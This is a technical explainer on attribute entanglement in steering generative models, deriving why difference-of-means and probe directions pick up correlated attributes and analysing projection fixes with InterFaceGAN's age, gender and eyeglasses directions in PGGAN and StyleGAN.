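# Attribute entanglement: why steering one concept also shifts correlated concepts

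## How a steering direction picks up a correlated attribute

Attribute entanglement is a side effect of steering a generative model, in which changing one attribute also changes another. Image generators and language models compute with long vectors of numbers, and a user can steer the output by adding a chosen vector to them. One such vector makes a face look older, and another makes a text more cheerful. Often the vector also has an unwanted effect, such as adding glasses to the older face or shifting the cheerful text to another subject. The unwanted change typically involves attributes that occurred together in the data.

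An attribute, or concept, is any property of an output that somebody can score: age, sentiment, the presence of a hat. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a random vector into a picture, users edit the input vector, known as the latent code. In a language model they edit an activation, the vector of several thousand numbers that the model computes at one layer for each word or word fragment. The same formula describes both cases:

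h' = h + s·d

Here h is the latent code or activation, d is the direction that represents the attribute, and s is the strength of the push. The model's weights don't change. Implementations differ. For example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make the push proportional to the length of h and apply it from the last prompt token onward.

Researchers usually find d in one of two ways. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of examples that lack the attribute from the average of examples that have it. The other method trains a linear probe, a classifier that learns to tell the two groups apart. The probe gives each activation h the score w·h, and its weight vector w can serve as the direction. Researchers who study image classifiers call such a direction a concept activation vector, and Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues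 note in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) that these vectors most often come from classifier weights. Steering with probe weights can work. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), adding them to the activations changed a model's answer about the targeted concept and left the rest of its scene description accurate.

### The difference of means

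A small model with two attributes is enough to show how a direction goes wrong. Let a be the target, say age, and b another attribute, say glasses. Each takes the value +1 or −1, each value covers half the examples, and the correlation between a and b is r. Suppose the network keeps the two perfectly apart, along orthogonal vectors u and v of length 1:

h = a·u + b·v + noise

Among the examples with a = +1, the average of b is r. Among those with a = −1 it is −r. The noise averages out, so the two group means are u + r·v and −u − r·v, and half their difference is

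d = u + r·v

The network stores age and glasses separately, but the age direction d still includes part of the glasses direction v. With a correlation of r = 0.5, three quarters of the old faces and one quarter of the young ones have glasses. Adding 2d therefore moves a face all the way from young to old and halfway from no glasses to glasses. The cosine similarity between d and v is r/√(1 + r²), or 0.45.

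More data of the same kind does not help, because even a million examples with r = 0.5 only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture. If the examples are instead selected so that half of each age group wears glasses, b averages zero in both groups and the difference of means contains only u. Matched pairs have the same effect, because two examples with the same b but different a differ by 2u plus noise.

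Random labelling errors are a milder problem than correlation. Flipping a random fraction p of the labels changes the expected direction to (1 − 2p)(u + r·v), which is shorter but points the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that mixing examples of a second behaviour into a language model's steering data systematically turned the steering vector away from the true one, while random corruption and mislabelling did not.

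In the extreme case, r equals 1 and no example breaks the correlation. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer image generators by adding a difference of means to the encoded text prompt. When they computed an age direction from prompts that paired "young woman" with "old man", the age edit also changed gender. They then wrote balanced pairs such as "young person" and "old person", averaged only over the tokens for "young" and "old", and got a cleaner edit. Because they changed both the prompts and the averaging, the before-and-after images don't show how much of the improvement came from balancing the prompts.

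The same entanglement can arise in language models. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built from a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The model succeeded on the contradiction items almost exactly when it answered "contradiction", so the vector mostly encoded a preference for one label over the other. Using the first principal component of the contrasts instead did no better, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

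Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect most directly, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, by introducing the correlation themselves. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, a mean-based steering vector reached a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction-following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. In the toy model, the cosine for two attributes of equal size cannot exceed 0.71 even at r = 1, so topic probably had a larger effect on these activations than the concepts did.

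The same experiment tests the main repair, the projection fix, which subtracts from d whatever part of it lies along v:

d' = d − (d·v)·v

In the toy model this returns u exactly. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the planted topic direction in this way, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above its value with balanced data. This method requires first knowing that topic is the problem and having a direction for it. Labels for the second attribute can supply that direction. *No Training Wheels* (2025) computes a difference of means between groups that share a class but differ in the confounding attribute. In the toy model, a is held fixed and the difference is 2v.

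### The linear probe on the same examples

A probe trained on the same skewed examples points elsewhere. Take a least-squares probe, which predicts a from h with the smallest average squared error, and let the noise have variance q in every dimension. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix of h, multiplied by the covariance between h and a. Along u and v, the covariance matrix has 1 + q on the diagonal and r off it, and the covariance with a is (1, r). Carrying out the multiplication and dropping the common scale gives

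w = (1 + q − r²)·u + r·q·v

Without noise, q = 0 and the glasses term vanishes, because the u coordinate determines a exactly and b adds no information. With noise, the u coordinate is an unreliable measure of age, so glasses become useful evidence about age and the least-squares solution gives them weight. At r = 0.5, the ratio of v to u is 0.06 for q = 0.1, 0.29 for q = 1 and 0.47 for q = 10. As q grows, the ratio approaches r, the contamination of the difference of means, but stays below it.

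Regularisation has the same effect as noise. Researchers often have fewer examples than the activation has dimensions. The estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse, so they add a constant λ to its diagonal to make it invertible. In the formula above, this replaces q with q + λ. As λ increases, the probe gets closer to the difference of means and contains more of the correlated attribute.

### Reading an attribute and changing it

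The probe looks like the safer direction in the toy model, but the model overstates its advantage because the noise is equally strong in every dimension. The standard account of unequal noise comes from a brain imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). It distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in them. A probe's weights are a filter, but steering requires something closer to a pattern.

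Their simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the ideal filter is (1, −1), even though channel 2 contains no signal. The signal enters the data along (1, 0) and the disturbance along (1, 1). Since (1, −1) equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), steering by adding the filter to the data raises the signal by two units and lowers the disturbance by one. A direction that reads the signal perfectly can therefore have a side effect when used for steering, even if the signal and the disturbance are uncorrelated. Steering with the difference of means, (1, 0), would have left the disturbance unchanged.

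In Haufe and colleagues' second example, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because channel 2 helps to cancel noise. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. They also prove that, for a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern.

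Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction between patterns and classifier weights to image classifiers. They showed that for a yes-or-no attribute, the pattern is the difference between the means of the groups with and without it. They planted artificial attributes in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and computed the true direction from pairs of images with and without the attribute. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, and on three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, although the weights separated the two groups better.

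Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of directions between a regularised probe and the difference of means in three instruction-tuned language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at an equal side effect, defined as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. Reading the concept worked best near the probe end, where a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% at the difference of means. Steering worked better towards the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. The best directions for reading and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

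The results for sentiment were less clear-cut. The best probe steered about as strongly as the difference of means. An intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The best layer for probing may also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, images and sound, probe accuracy peaked at layer 27 and the steering effect at layer 20.

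The difference of means can still pick up correlated attributes. In the toy model, applying the conversion rule to the probe gives u + r·v, the contaminated direction again, because a pattern includes everything that varies with the label, whatever the reason. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future research. Sadeghi and Becker's side-effect measure can miss the problem, since a direction can barely disturb neutral sentences and still shift a correlated attribute in the texts that matter. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) favours the mean difference in an idealised setting where one vector carries every negative example to its positive partner. If each pair consists of a young woman and an old man, that vector changes gender as well as age.

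The choice of estimator therefore affects which unwanted components end up in the steering direction. The difference of means includes attributes that correlate with the label, but is unaffected by variation unrelated to it. The probe's direction includes less of a correlated attribute when the noise is equal in all directions, but can tilt towards unrelated variation when the noise is uneven.

### Where the coupling can sit

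So far, the side effect has come from skewed examples. If that is the only cause, balancing the examples removes the side effect, and so does projection, provided that v is known and is itself clean. But a side effect can also have three other causes, and these fixes are less effective against them.

The model may store the two attributes jointly. A network trained on data where they almost always coincide gains little from representing them separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a hair-colour classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which gender matched the hair-colour label in 98% of cases. The classifier learned to use gender features instead of hair. Balanced examples cannot recover a distinction that the network never encoded. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues,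 2022) shows that the true factors behind an image can be recovered, even when they are statistically dependent, if the embedding (the network's vector for the image) is an invertible linear mixture of them and some assumptions hold about how each factor affects the pixels. If two factors have collapsed onto one vector, the mixture has no inverse and no direction separates them.

Suppose u and v, the unit vectors for attributes a and b, have cosine c instead of 0, and later layers read each attribute by taking the dot product of h with its vector. Balanced examples still give u as the steering direction, but a step of length 1 along u now changes the reading of b by c. Projecting out v leaves u − c·v. Adding this vector to h doesn't change the reading of b, but it changes the reading of a by only 1 − c². That is 0.75 of the original effect for c = 0.5 and 0.19 for c = 0.9. Raising the strength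 to compensate pushes the activation further from the states the model normally produces.

Later layers can also introduce a correlated attribute that the steering direction itself does not contain. Suppose a later layer adds k·v, a multiple of the glasses direction, whenever it receives the age direction u, because age predicted glasses in the training data. If u and v are orthogonal at the steered layer, recomputing the age direction from balanced examples gives u again, and projecting out v leaves it unchanged. Steering with u − k·v would cancel the later addition, but k has to be measured from outputs because the geometry at the steered layer does not determine it. There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Xenos and colleagues cite two recent studies to support the claim that orthogonal directions do not guarantee independent changes in behaviour, but their own experiments do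 not trace the cause.

Finally, the attributes may overlap in meaning. Wrinkles are part of looking old, so an edit that adds years without changing the skin has changed the definition of the attribute. Erogullari and colleagues found very similar directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" in a dataset of celebrity faces, and attributed this to how often the three occur together. That is surely part of the explanation, but a smile lifts the cheeks and often parts the lips, so a new sample of photographs would show the same pattern. Balancing the dataset would require many smiling faces with unmoved cheeks, and projection would subtract part of the smile. Either may be worth doing for a particular purpose, but neither removes the overlap, and the choice depends on what the user means by the attribute.

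Measuring the cosine between d and v can help narrow down the cause. If the cosine drops to zero once the examples are balanced, the overlap came from the sample. If it stays well above zero, the overlap comes from the model's representations or the meaning of the attributes. If it is near zero but the output still shows the side effect, the later layers are the likely cause. Several of these causes can occur together, and the cosine depends on how well both directions were estimated, so the test can suggest a cause but can't prove it.

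### Three meanings of "conditional"

Papers on repairs use the word "conditional" for three different techniques. In InterFaceGAN, a method for editing GAN-generated faces, the projection fix is called "conditional manipulation" because it changes one attribute on the condition that another stays the same. The result is still a single direction used for every image.

In work on language models, "conditional steering" means applying the push only when the input passes a test. "Gated steering" is a less ambiguous name. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Steering on every question made their LLaMA model withhold an answer on 7% of the questions it had been getting right. Steering only on questions that a probe had flagged as likely failures reduced this loss to 2% and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain wrong answers. The gate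 made almost no difference to the loss in their Gemma model, where it was below 1% to begin with. A gate changes which inputs receive the push but not the direction itself, so if d contains r·v, every input that passes the test still receives r·v.

The third usage comes from image editing, where the path of an attribute-conditioned edit can depend on the attributes the image already has. *IDEEA* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the term input-independent steering for the contrasting approach, which applies one vector to all inputs. In the toy model, old and young faces differ by 2u on average, both among faces with glasses and among faces without. Comparing old and young faces within each group therefore removes the contamination, just as balanced examples do, but a fixed direction would work equally well here because the difference is the same in both groups. An edit that varies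 from image to image is better only if the right path also varies, for instance if ageing moves the latent code one way for faces with glasses and another way for faces without.

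## Age, gender and eyeglasses in InterFaceGAN

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images. After training, users keep only the generator. Training does not assign particular numbers in the vector to age, gender or glasses.

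In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) showed that such attributes nonetheless correspond approximately to directions in the space of latent codes. They called their method InterFaceGAN and also measured how much the directions overlap. One of the generators they studied, PGGAN ("progressive GAN"), learned to produce portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity photographs. Its latent code has 512 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. PGGAN is an unusually clean case because these numbers are uncorrelated from the start.

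### From generated faces to directions

Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The gender score measures how male a face looks to the classifier, which was trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, the top and bottom 2%. They left out the middle because the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces when the attribute is age.

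InterFaceGAN then trains a linear support vector machine on the latent codes of the selected faces. This finds the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that separates the codes of high-scoring faces from those of low-scoring faces with the widest margin. The attribute's direction is the boundary's normal vector n, which has length 1 and is at right angles to the boundary. To edit a face, a user adds a multiple of n to its code z and passes the result to the generator. Because the support vector machine separates the codes using scores that the image classifier gave to the pictures, n links a position in the latent space to a property of the finished picture.

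The boundaries correctly classified more than 95% of held-out faces from the two extremes. Over the whole range of faces, accuracy fell to between 75 and 90%, depending on the attribute. Guessing would give about 50%, so a single direction captures much of each attribute, but far from all of it. Some of the errors must come from the ambiguous faces that the selection left out, where the classifier's score is unreliable.

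The direction is the weight vector of a classifier. Haufe and colleagues' correction for such weights leaves it unchanged, because the covariance of PGGAN's codes is the identity matrix. If an attribute's score depends on the code mainly through one direction, a probe and a difference of means will give nearly the same vector. The side effects in PGGAN therefore need another explanation.

### Why the cosine measures entanglement

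Suppose that the score of each attribute is proportional to how far the code lies from that attribute's boundary. For attribute i the score is then

yᵢ = λᵢ·(nᵢ·z)

where λᵢ is a constant that converts distance into units of the score. With several attributes, the normal vectors become the columns of a matrix N and the constants go on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, so that y = ΛNᵀz. The average score is zero, because the average code is zero. The covariance matrix of the scores is

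E[yyᵀ] = ΛNᵀ·E[zzᵀ]·NΛ = ΛNᵀNΛ

The last step holds because E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix when the 512 numbers are independent with variance 1. The entry for attributes i and j is λᵢλⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ). Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two scores, λᵢ and λⱼ, leaves nᵢ·nⱼ, which is the cosine similarity of the two directions because both vectors have length 1. In this model, that cosine is the correlation between the two attributes across generated faces.

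The same cosine also gives the side effect of an edit. Moving s units along nᵢ changes the score of attribute j by s·λⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ), or s·(nᵢ·nⱼ) standard deviations. If the cosine is zero, the edit does not change attribute j.

For PGGAN, Shen and colleagues computed the cosines between the five normal vectors and the correlations between the classifier's scores on the generated faces.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
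|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Pose and smile had cosines near zero with every other attribute, and their scores were almost uncorrelated with the other scores. The correlations for the three entangled pairs were 8 to 14% smaller than the cosines. Some shortfall is expected, because any part of a score that varies independently of the other attributes adds to its variance but not to the covariance. The agreement is good considering how rough the linear assumption is.

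A step of 2 units along the age direction makes a face that is average on all three attributes 2 standard deviations older. Because of these cosines, it also moves the face 0.98 standard deviations towards male and 0.76 towards glasses. The face then scores as more male than about 84% of generated faces, and higher for glasses than about 78%.

### Where the overlap comes from

Shen and colleagues trace the overlap to CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. A generator that imitates the dataset well will reproduce this pattern, and the correlations between scores confirm that PGGAN does. Pose and smile also fit this explanation, since there is little reason for either to correlate with age or gender in photographs of celebrities.

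PGGAN turns a code of uncorrelated numbers into faces in which age and gender are correlated. If both scores are linear in the code, the covariance formula implies that the age and gender directions are not orthogonal. A generator with orthogonal directions would produce as many old women as old men, and would match its training data less well. Under the linear model, then, the entanglement comes from matching the training data accurately, and longer training on the same photographs would not remove it.

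In PGGAN, unlike in the toy model of the previous section, the coupling comes from the mapping from codes to images, so drawing more random codes and refitting the boundary would give the same overlap. But balancing the examples would help. Suppose a researcher selects old and young faces so that the two groups have the same average gender score. That score is proportional to the code's overlap with the gender direction, so the difference between the two groups' mean codes has no component along that direction. In the linear model, this difference is exactly the age direction with gender projected out, so balancing and projection give the same result.

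Because the scores come from finished images, the directions also reflect what the later layers do. If a later layer added glasses whenever it received the signal for age, old faces would get higher glasses scores, the support vector machine would tilt the glasses direction towards age, and the cosine between the two directions would increase. Projection can then remove the overlap, at least to the extent that the effect is linear.

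One weakness of this evidence is that the directions and the correlations both depend on the same image classifier. If that classifier treats glasses as a sign of age, it gives faces with glasses higher age scores regardless of how old they otherwise look, which raises the values in both columns of the table. The columns would therefore agree even if the classifier had exaggerated the overlap. Their agreement supports the linear model of the scores but doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from the faces themselves. Training the same generator on photographs without the correlation would be a much better test of where the overlap comes from.

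### Removing gender from the age direction

To change age while preserving gender, the projection fix subtracts 0.49 times the gender direction from the age direction. The resulting direction has an overlap of 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 with gender. Its length is the square root of 1 − 0.49², or about 0.87, so the user divides it by 0.87 to restore its length to 1.

The subtraction also changes the overlap with glasses, although nobody asked for that. Before it, the cosine between age and glasses was 0.38. Afterwards it is

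(0.38 − 0.49 × 0.52) / 0.87 = 0.14

Removing the gender component from the age direction also removes more than half of its overlap with glasses, because the direction pointed partly towards male faces, which more often have glasses. Removing the remaining glasses component shortens the direction only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86 of its original length.

A third attribute does not always benefit in this way. For example, a beard direction might be orthogonal to age but have a cosine of 0.5 with gender (both values are invented). The raw age direction would then not affect beards. After the gender projection, its cosine with the beard direction would be −0.49 × 0.5 / 0.87, or −0.28, so ageing a face would tend to remove its beard. Projection protects the attributes that the user lists, but it can make the side effect on an unlisted attribute smaller or larger.

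The fix weakens the edit, though only modestly at the cosines in the table. One unit along the rescaled direction raises age by 0.87 standard deviations, so the user has to move 1.15 times as far to get the same ageing. Li, Jin and Zhu (2021) note more generally in *Surrogate Gradient Field for Latent Space Manipulation* that making InterFaceGAN's directions orthogonal can sacrifice performance for disentanglement.

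### Preserving two attributes at once

Adding glasses without changing age or gender takes more care, because age and gender overlap with each other. The new direction has the form

d = n_glasses − α·n_age − β·n_gender

and its overlap with both n_age and n_gender has to be zero. Taking the dot product with each of them gives two equations:

α + 0.49β = 0.38

0.49α + β = 0.52

The solution is α = 0.16 and β = 0.44. The remaining length is 0.84, so getting the full effect on glasses requires moving about 1.19 times as far. The age coefficient, α, is less than half the raw cosine of 0.38 because most of the overlap between glasses and age disappears once gender is removed.

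It is tempting to skip the equations and subtract each raw projection in turn, which gives n_glasses − 0.38·n_age − 0.52·n_gender. This subtracts the part that age and gender share twice. The overlap of the result with age is

0.38 − 0.38 − 0.52 × 0.49 = −0.25

and its overlap with gender is 0.52 − 0.38 × 0.49 − 0.52 = −0.19. After rescaling to length 1, the cosines are −0.29 and −0.21. The user wanted to add glasses and nothing else, but this direction also makes the face younger and more feminine.

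Recomputing the overlap between the two subtractions is better but still not enough. After age has gone, the overlap with gender is 0.33 instead of 0.52. Subtracting 0.33 times the gender direction brings gender to exactly zero, but it puts back an overlap of −0.16 with age, because the gender direction itself contains some age. Repeating the pair of subtractions shrinks this residue by a factor of 0.49² each time, so the procedure does eventually reach the right answer. Solving the equations gets there in one step. For any number of preserved attributes, with their directions as the columns of a matrix B, the solution is

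d = n − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀn

Shen and colleagues subtract the projection onto the whole plane that the preserved directions span. Another approach penalizes overlap between the directions during training, so they need no correction afterwards.

Researchers have also used this geometry to produce training data. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) addresses classifiers that rely on a protected attribute, such as gender, because it correlates with the target in their training set. For each random code, the method computes a partner with the same target score and the opposite protected score. The generated pairs form a dataset in which the two attributes are no longer correlated. If c is the cosine between the target direction n_t and the protected direction n_p, and both boundaries pass through the origin, the partner is

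z' = z − [2(n_p·z)/(1 − c²)]·(n_p − c·n_t)

The vector in the last bracket is the protected direction after the projection fix, and the factor in front of it makes the step just long enough to reverse the protected score. The step's length depends on the latent code, but every step is along the same line.

With glasses as the target and gender as the protected attribute, c is 0.52 in Shen and colleagues' measurements. A face that is 1 standard deviation more male than average then has to move 2.34 units to reverse its gender score, instead of the 2 units it would need if the directions were orthogonal. Its glasses score stays the same, but the face becomes about 0.8 standard deviations younger, compared with 0.98 for the same gender reversal along the raw direction. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reimplemented the method as a baseline, using a 512-dimensional PGGAN and 160,000 generated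 images to separate the label "Male" from 26 other attributes one by one. Treating the attributes separately keeps the algebra simple, but each set of partners preserves only its own target.

### The evidence from re-scored faces

The evidence for projection in the first paper is mostly pictures. Shen and colleagues show faces before and after an edit, with both the raw and the corrected direction, and the corrected edits look cleaner. But readers can't judge from selected examples how often the correction works or how much of the side effect remains.

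The longer journal version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), adds a numerical test that rescores the faces after moving them along each direction. On PGGAN, the age direction raised the age score by 0.50, the gender score by 0.35 and the glasses score by 0.08. The glasses direction raised the gender score (by 0.37) more than the glasses score (by 0.24).

This result is compatible with the cosines. A cosine of 0.52 implies a side effect about half as large as the main effect only when both are measured in standard deviations. The re-scoring measures changes in units of the classifier's score, so their sizes also depend on the constants λ from the covariance formula. If every edit used the same step length, the effect of the age direction on gender implies a constant for gender of 0.35/0.49 = 0.71, and the effect of the glasses direction on gender implies 0.37/0.52, which is also 0.71. The direct effect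 of the glasses direction implies a constant for glasses of 0.24. Multiplying this by the cosine of 0.38 predicts that the age direction will raise the glasses score by 0.09, and the measured increase was 0.08.

The linear model fits these numbers closely, and the odd result for glasses arises because the gender score is about three times as sensitive to a step in the latent space as the glasses score. This is probably because glasses are either present or absent, so a moderate step leaves most faces without them and their scores unchanged, while any step can make a face look slightly more masculine. The cosine alone is therefore a poor guide to what a viewer will notice, since a small overlap with a sensitive attribute may be more visible than a large overlap with an insensitive one.

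*InterFaceGAN* re-scores only the raw directions for PGGAN, but the linear model can be used to predict the effects of the projected ones. At the same step length, moving along the age direction with gender preserved should raise the age score by 0.50 × 0.87 = 0.44, leave the gender score unchanged and raise the glasses score by about 0.03. Moving along the glasses direction with age and gender preserved should raise the glasses score by 0.20 and leave the other two unchanged. These predictions are plausible for moderate steps because the model predicted the effects of the raw directions well, but the published PGGAN scores do not include the comparison before and after projection needed to test them.

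### Long steps and individual faces

Every calculation so far has assumed that scores change in proportion to distance, which cannot hold for arbitrarily long steps. Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well close to the boundary, but beyond about 5 units the face no longer looked like the same person. They call this the distance effect.

The distribution of the codes suggests why the limit lies there. For a random code z and a direction n of length 1, the distance n·z follows a standard normal distribution. It exceeds 5 in either direction less than once in a million draws, so the generator has had almost no training on such codes. The edited code is unusual because so much of its length lies along one attribute's direction. Its overall length stays within the normal variation, rising only from about 22.6 for a typical code to about 23.2 after a move of 5 units away from the boundary.

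Entanglement makes long edits worse. Moving a face 5 units along the raw age direction also shifts it 2.45 standard deviations towards male, enough to make an average face more male than over 99% of generated faces. This shift may account for part of the lost identity. Projection removes the gender drift, but if the 5-unit limit also applies to the corrected direction, the largest possible change in age falls from 5 standard deviations to 4.4.

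Even for short steps, the projection fix works only on average. The gradient of a score at a given face is the direction in which the score rises fastest. By Stein's lemma, if the codes are normally distributed, the covariance between the code and any smooth score equals the average gradient of that score. A least-squares direction therefore averages these gradients over all faces, and a support vector machine should find something similar. Making the age direction orthogonal to the average gradient for gender keeps the gender score constant on average, but if the gradient differs from face to face, one face may still become more masculine and another more feminine. The accuracy of 75 to 90% over all faces is low enough to allow for such differences.

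Li and colleagues compared InterFaceGAN with an attribute-conditioned edit that recomputes its direction at every step. They trained a network that takes a latent code and the attributes of its image and reproduces the code. The change in the network's output when the attributes change slightly gives a local direction for the edit. A stronger edit nearly always changes more, so they measured side effects over a range of strengths. At each strength they recorded the share of 100 faces that acquired the target attribute and the average share of 47 other attributes that stayed the same. The score is the area under the curve that relates these two shares, and the best possible value is 1.

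On a PGGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, InterFaceGAN scored 0.876 for gender, 0.856 for smile and 0.876 for black hair, but only 0.442 for baldness, which is correlated with gender. The method with local directions scored 0.912, 0.896 and 0.897 on the first three and 0.799 on baldness. InterFaceGAN's high score for gender is consistent with the cosines in the table above, because a gender edit that also changed age and glasses in every face, but nothing else, would still leave 45 of the 47 other attributes unchanged. Side effects are unlikely to explain all of the low score for baldness, because if the edit always succeeded, a score of 0.442 would mean that it changed an average of 26 other attributes. It probably also failed to make many of the faces bald.

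These results favour local directions where attributes are strongly entangled, but they do not test projection. Li and colleagues trained each InterFaceGAN direction independently and did not remove the overlaps, so projecting out gender first might close part of the gap for baldness. How much it would close depends on how well the average gradient describes individual faces. It also depends on the latent space, because the covariance formula requires uncorrelated codes. In the intermediate space of StyleGAN, a later face generator, the codes are correlated, and an age direction can still add glasses after projection.

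## StyleGAN's age direction that still adds eyeglasses

StyleGAN, introduced by Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, generates more realistic faces than PGGAN and has two latent spaces instead of one. The first space, Z, contains the usual input codes. Each code z is a vector of 512 independent, normally distributed numbers. StyleGAN adds an eight-layer mapping network that turns z into w, a vector of 512 numbers in the second space, W. The part of the generator that draws the picture receives w at each of its 18 layers, where w sets how strongly the layer's features contribute. A user can edit either z or w.

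### The case for W

In Z, each combination of attributes has to be as common among random codes as it is in the training photographs. Suppose the photographs include no men with long hair. If masculinity and hair length each had a straight axis in Z, one corner would represent long-haired men, and random codes would regularly land there. Training therefore bends the axes until that corner disappears. The distribution of codes in W isn't fixed, so the mapping network can keep the axes straight and produce few codes in that corner. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour straight axes because generating realistic faces should be easier when the attributes are already separate.

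The covariance formula for PGGAN leads to the same expectation. If the codes have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the scores of attributes i and j is λᵢλⱼ·(nᵢᵀΣnⱼ). In Z, Σ is the identity matrix, so correlated attributes must have directions that are not orthogonal. In W, Σ doesn't have to be the identity, so older faces can wear glasses more often even when the age and glasses directions are orthogonal, as in the toy model at the start of this report.

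To test the idea, Karras and colleagues fitted a separating hyperplane for each of 40 attributes and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the plane a code was on. They combined the results into one score, where lower is better and 1 is perfect. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z, and StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator gave 6.52 in W but 170.29 in Z, so Z can become very tangled when the generator no longer draws directly from it.

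W is clearly the better space for reading attributes, but this score does not measure the side effects of steering.

### Glasses without a glasses component

Shen and colleagues applied InterFaceGAN to StyleGAN's two latent spaces, Z and W, and compared the age directions. Edits close to the boundary looked much alike in both spaces. Longer edits worked better in W. In the published example, they changed hair length and face shape in Z but not in W. The older face still acquired glasses in both spaces.

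In Z, projecting the glasses direction out of the age direction stopped the age edit from adding eyeglasses. In W, the two directions were already nearly orthogonal, so the projection barely changed the edit, which still added eyeglasses. Shen and colleagues concluded that W sometimes stores attributes that occur together in the training data as a single coupled "style".

Their evidence was again a set of pictures, but *InterFaceGAN* also applied its re-scoring test to both spaces, using 2,000 generated faces.

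| Edit | Score that changes | Change in Z | Change in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Gender | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Age | Glasses | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Glasses | Age | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Glasses | Gender | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Glasses | Glasses | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Moving from Z to W cut the age edit's effect on gender by five sixths, but its effect on glasses by only three eighths. The edit also preserved identity better in W. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean less similar faces, it changed identity by 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W.

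The same scores give an estimate of how far W departs from the linear model. In that model, a step along the age direction changes the glasses score by the cosine between the two directions times the effect of an equal step along the glasses direction. PGGAN's scores fit this closely. In W, the age edit raised the glasses score by 0.20 and the glasses edit raised it by 0.41, which implies a cosine of 0.49. The glasses edit raised the age score by 0.09 and the age edit raised it by 0.54, which implies a cosine of 0.17. These two values differ, and neither is close to the measured cosine, which is almost zero.

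### Why a zero cosine is not enough

The cosine compares the normal vectors of two classifiers, while the side effect of an edit depends on how the glasses score changes along the edit's path. The cosine reflects the side effect if the glasses score is a linear function of the code and the classifier has found the score's true direction, but either condition can fail.

In an invented example of the first failure, x and y are independent standard normal coordinates, and the face looks older as x rises. The generator draws glasses whenever y is above 0 or x is above 2. Only about 2% of random faces have x above 2, so nearly all faces with glasses have them because of y. A least-squares glasses direction therefore points almost exactly along y, and its cosine with the age direction is 0.07. Yet raising x by 2 for every face increases the share with glasses from 51% to 75%, or to 72% after the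 projection fix. The glasses direction was fitted to faces whose glasses depended almost entirely on y, but the edit moves many faces into the region where x also produces glasses.

*InterFaceGAN* suggests the other failure, that a linear classifier may find inaccurate boundaries in W because codes there follow a more complicated distribution than codes in Z. A non-linear classifier might do better. If that is the whole explanation, the coupling is in the estimated directions, and better estimates would reveal an overlap that projection could remove. If the generator behaves as in the invented example, the coupling is in its later layers, and no fixed glasses direction describes it fully. Re-scoring cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases the age edit adds glasses even though the estimated age and glasses directions have a cosine near zero.

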